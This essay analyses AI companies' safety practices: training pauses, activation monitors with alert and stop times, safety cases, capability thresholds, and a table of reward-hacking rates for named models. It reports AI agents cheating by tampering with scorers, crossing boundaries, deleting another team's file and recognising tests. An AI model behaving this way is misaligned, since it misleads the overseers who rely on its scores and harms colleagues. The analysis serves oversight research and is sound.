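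OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company did no reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while staff strengthened the closed environments in which models train and extended their monitoring. Many workloads involving Astra stayed on hold until they could meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment".

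OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. If the smaller runs produced a model that cheated on 2% of its tasks, and better training lowered this to 0.5%, the evidence of alignment would be stronger, but readers still couldn't tell from the announcement whether the large run could go ahead. Smaller runs may also miss tricks that only a larger model would find, as happened in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

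The part of the announcement most relevant to learned objectives is about OpenAI's reward models. The company wants them to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task. It is also training models to be more honest about their actions and to exploit fewer weaknesses in rewards and graders. This work should reduce error, but OpenAI gives no figure for the present error and no target.

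OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 actions in the hour these two steps allow. The rule is still sensible, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

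Other companies did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its safety guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviours that might require such a pause. Without a published limit on those behaviours, an outsider can't check whether Anthropic's guardrails were good enough to make a pause unnecessary, or whether OpenAI's two-week pause was long enough.

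### Safety cases and stopping times

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

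In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜淑情 reports that developers must explain in these documents how training will make the model behave as intended, how they will confine it and how they will monitor it. The guidelines call for people and programs to review the training data and for developers to tune the graders. AI agents should find and repair faulty tasks that a model could exploit to get a high score, and developers should track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. These measures address the learned objective itself and resemble the first step of the procedure for finding a tolerance, in which a company looks for existing errors in the reward. 卜's account does not describe the later steps, in which the company decides on an acceptable loss and measures it.

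OpenAI instead relies on a decision procedure. The training team writes a safety case, and someone else looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically. Leaders also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

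These are good checks on weak arguments, and the veto can stop a run. But leaders have no agreed level of acceptable risk for deciding when to use it. One might stop a run over a 1% chance of a serious incident while another accepts 5%, and they might never discover the difference. The dissent report could help by requiring both to state their figures.

On 18 November OpenAI published another account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use inside the company and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, the only numerical limit in the report. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online.

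It is much easier to verify how long a system takes to stop than whether its reward error is acceptable. OpenAI can press the switch 1,000 times, and if every stop takes less than 35 seconds, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 stops would take longer. But OpenAI's switch, like the power switch that a commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed, helps only if someone or something notices the danger. A chatbot that slightly overrates bad medical advice would give nobody a reason to press it.

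### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the severe-risk policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most of the policies rely on capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to what it calls tracked categories, the first of which is biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's latest public report on its models' capabilities, tests and safeguards, separately assesses whether the models reach the framework's "High" and "Critical" levels in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. Because OpenAI wrote these levels before it built the models, the levels pass the third test. The August pause shows that they can also pass the fourth, at least in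 part, since some Astra work stopped on preliminary evidence and some continued under tighter security.

However, OpenAI can learn little about its reward models from the levels. Two equally capable models could have been trained with very different reward models, and limits on perplexity have the same weakness.

OpenAI can also depart from its own requirements. An internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This ties OpenAI's requirements to its rivals' conduct, which allows the same drift as a moving baseline for marginal risk.

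Anthropic's policy has addressed misaligned goals more directly. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, quotes a requirement to identify the most relevant risks from a model with such goals and explain how the company has reduced them "to acceptable levels". The policy didn't define "acceptable" with a number. High-risk cases go to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

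In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular risk reports. It had published a pilot report the previous autumn on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that could later lead to a catastrophe, and judged that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Many readers would accept that phrase for a risk of 1 in 1,000 and for a risk of 1 in a million. The report explained the reasoning behind the judgement, so critics can challenge it, but a critic who thought the risk was ten times higher might have described it in the same words.

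Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", and its model cards report whether a model has reached one. It also sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches those levels. Developers rarely describe a safety margin this explicitly. According to the 2025 comparison, when a model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of the company's internal safety and compliance councils must review and approve a response plan. Like OpenAI's levels, the margin applies to what the model can do, and the company has not published an equivalent for errors in its rewards.

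Outside researchers have scored such policies on whether they state how much risk is acceptable. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Among the most serious gaps was that companies generally failed to define a numerical risk tolerance. They also generally failed to say which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

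Those scores predate the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. They also concern catastrophic risk, so a company could earn full marks on risk tolerance by limiting the yearly chance of a disaster and still have no limit on the error in a reward model. It would have to derive the error limit from the disaster limit, as Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires.

### Published error rates

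Some companies publish the accuracy of reward models that they release for other developers. Nvidia reported that a reward model it released in 2024 chose the better answer in 94.1% of comparisons on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. This result passes the first two tests because it is a number and it describes a learned objective. But Nvidia used it to rank the model against other reward models and did not compare it with a required minimum. Developers who use the model have to decide for themselves whether about six wrong choices in 100 are too many for their purpose.

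The most advanced companies publish much more about behaviour than about rewards. Since the Claude 4 system card in 2025, Anthropic has reported how often its models cheat on programming tasks. OpenAI's cards discuss the limits of such measurements. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the gaps in its monitoring and signs that the model could recognise tests. The warning accurately describes what testing can show, and it would apply equally to a system that had met a numerical limit.

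Since 1 December 2026, outsiders have also been able to consult Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on safety tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Its reward hacking test gives AI agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, somebody asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deletes a large file that another team is still using.

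The rates below for OpenAI's two models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's page. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal, and the other three come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
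| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be noise, and a company choosing an agent should take them seriously. They also suggest that developers can reduce reward hacking, since models released within a few weeks of one another have such different rates. The test can't show why the rates differ. OpenAI may have better reward models or better training tasks, or its models may be better at recognising when someone is likely to check.

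Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for MIRI, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. This is consistent with Gray Swan's low rates for the newest models, because a model could cheat less often but more cleverly. The count may therefore miss more of the cheating by the most capable models than by others.

A single average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed or how serious it is. Each score is the mean of 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company could accept the first pattern in many products, but the second would be unacceptable if that one scenario resembled the product's main task. Gray Swan's average also gives deleting a colleague's files the same weight as a trivial shortcut, much as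 plain ranking accuracy gives all misordered pairs the same weight.

These rates could be used to set a limit on behaviour. With a maximum of 5%, only the two OpenAI models and both Claude models in the table would pass. With a maximum of 10%, Gemini 4 Neon would pass too. Nobody has yet given a reason to prefer one figure to the other. Anyone choosing a limit now would know which current models would fail, so the limit would be a fair test only of later models.

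### The four tests applied

The table applies the tests to the main practices. In the last column, "In part" means that a bad result can stop some work, or that leaders can decide to go ahead anyway.

| Practice | Is there a published numerical limit? | What it applies to | Fixed before the results? | Does a bad result stop work or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | Behaviour | No limit on sycophancy existed | No, OpenAI overrode testers' doubts |
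| OpenAI's launch reviews since May 2025 | No | Behaviour | The kinds of problem, but no level | In part |
| OpenAI's capability levels | No, described in words | Capabilities | Yes | In part |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run, August 2026 | No | Evidence of alignment | No published standard | Yes, for that run |
| OpenAI's alert and stopping times | Yes, in minutes or seconds | Monitoring and shutdown | Yes | Yes, an unresolved critical alert pauses the activity |
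| Anthropic's 2025 requirement on misaligned goals | No, "acceptable levels" | Risk from the model | Only the wording | In part |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | They vary by test | Capabilities | Yes | In part, a council reviews the response |
| Nvidia's reward model score | No, a score without a minimum | Reward model | No | No |
| Gray Swan's tracker | No, a rate without a maximum | Behaviour | No | No, Gray Swan can't stop a release |

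None of these practices passes all four tests. Only one measures a learned objective, and it sets no limit on how wrong that objective may be. The strictest numerical limits are on how fast people and machines must react once something has gone wrong.

### Why companies rely on judgement

Companies have some good reasons for this. In April 2025, OpenAI had plenty of scores for GPT-4o, but its testers' vague unease turned out to be a better guide, and the company learned to distrust numbers that conflict with what testers notice. OpenAI also points out that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, so a list of limits will always have gaps.

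The number of tests creates a practical difficulty as well. If a company runs 200 independent tests and each has a 1% chance of failing a perfectly good model, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

A rule that any failure blocks a launch would then stop most good models. Either someone has to judge which failures are real, or the company has to choose the few limits that matter most and measure them much more precisely, as in the specimen tolerance for medical questions.

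OpenAI's other reason is that each new level of capability makes models complex in new ways, which is close to Byrnes's argument. If this is right, a limit that suited the last model may be wrong for the next. But the same complexity makes judgement less reliable. A chief scientist who can't predict how a new model will behave doesn't have insight that could replace a limit, and is also under pressure to meet a release date.

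These reasons support using judgement alongside limits, but not alone. OpenAI's launch reviews already let a tester's impression block a model whose scores look good. A company could also refuse to release a model that has failed one of a few chosen limits, however favourable testers' impressions are. The FAA similarly wants both a low enough calculated failure rate and no contrary evidence from experience.

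The company with the medical chatbot would then withhold the system if doctors found more dangerous answers than the limit allowed. If the answers passed but a doctor came away uneasy after a day of talking to the system, the company would withhold it until somebody found out why.
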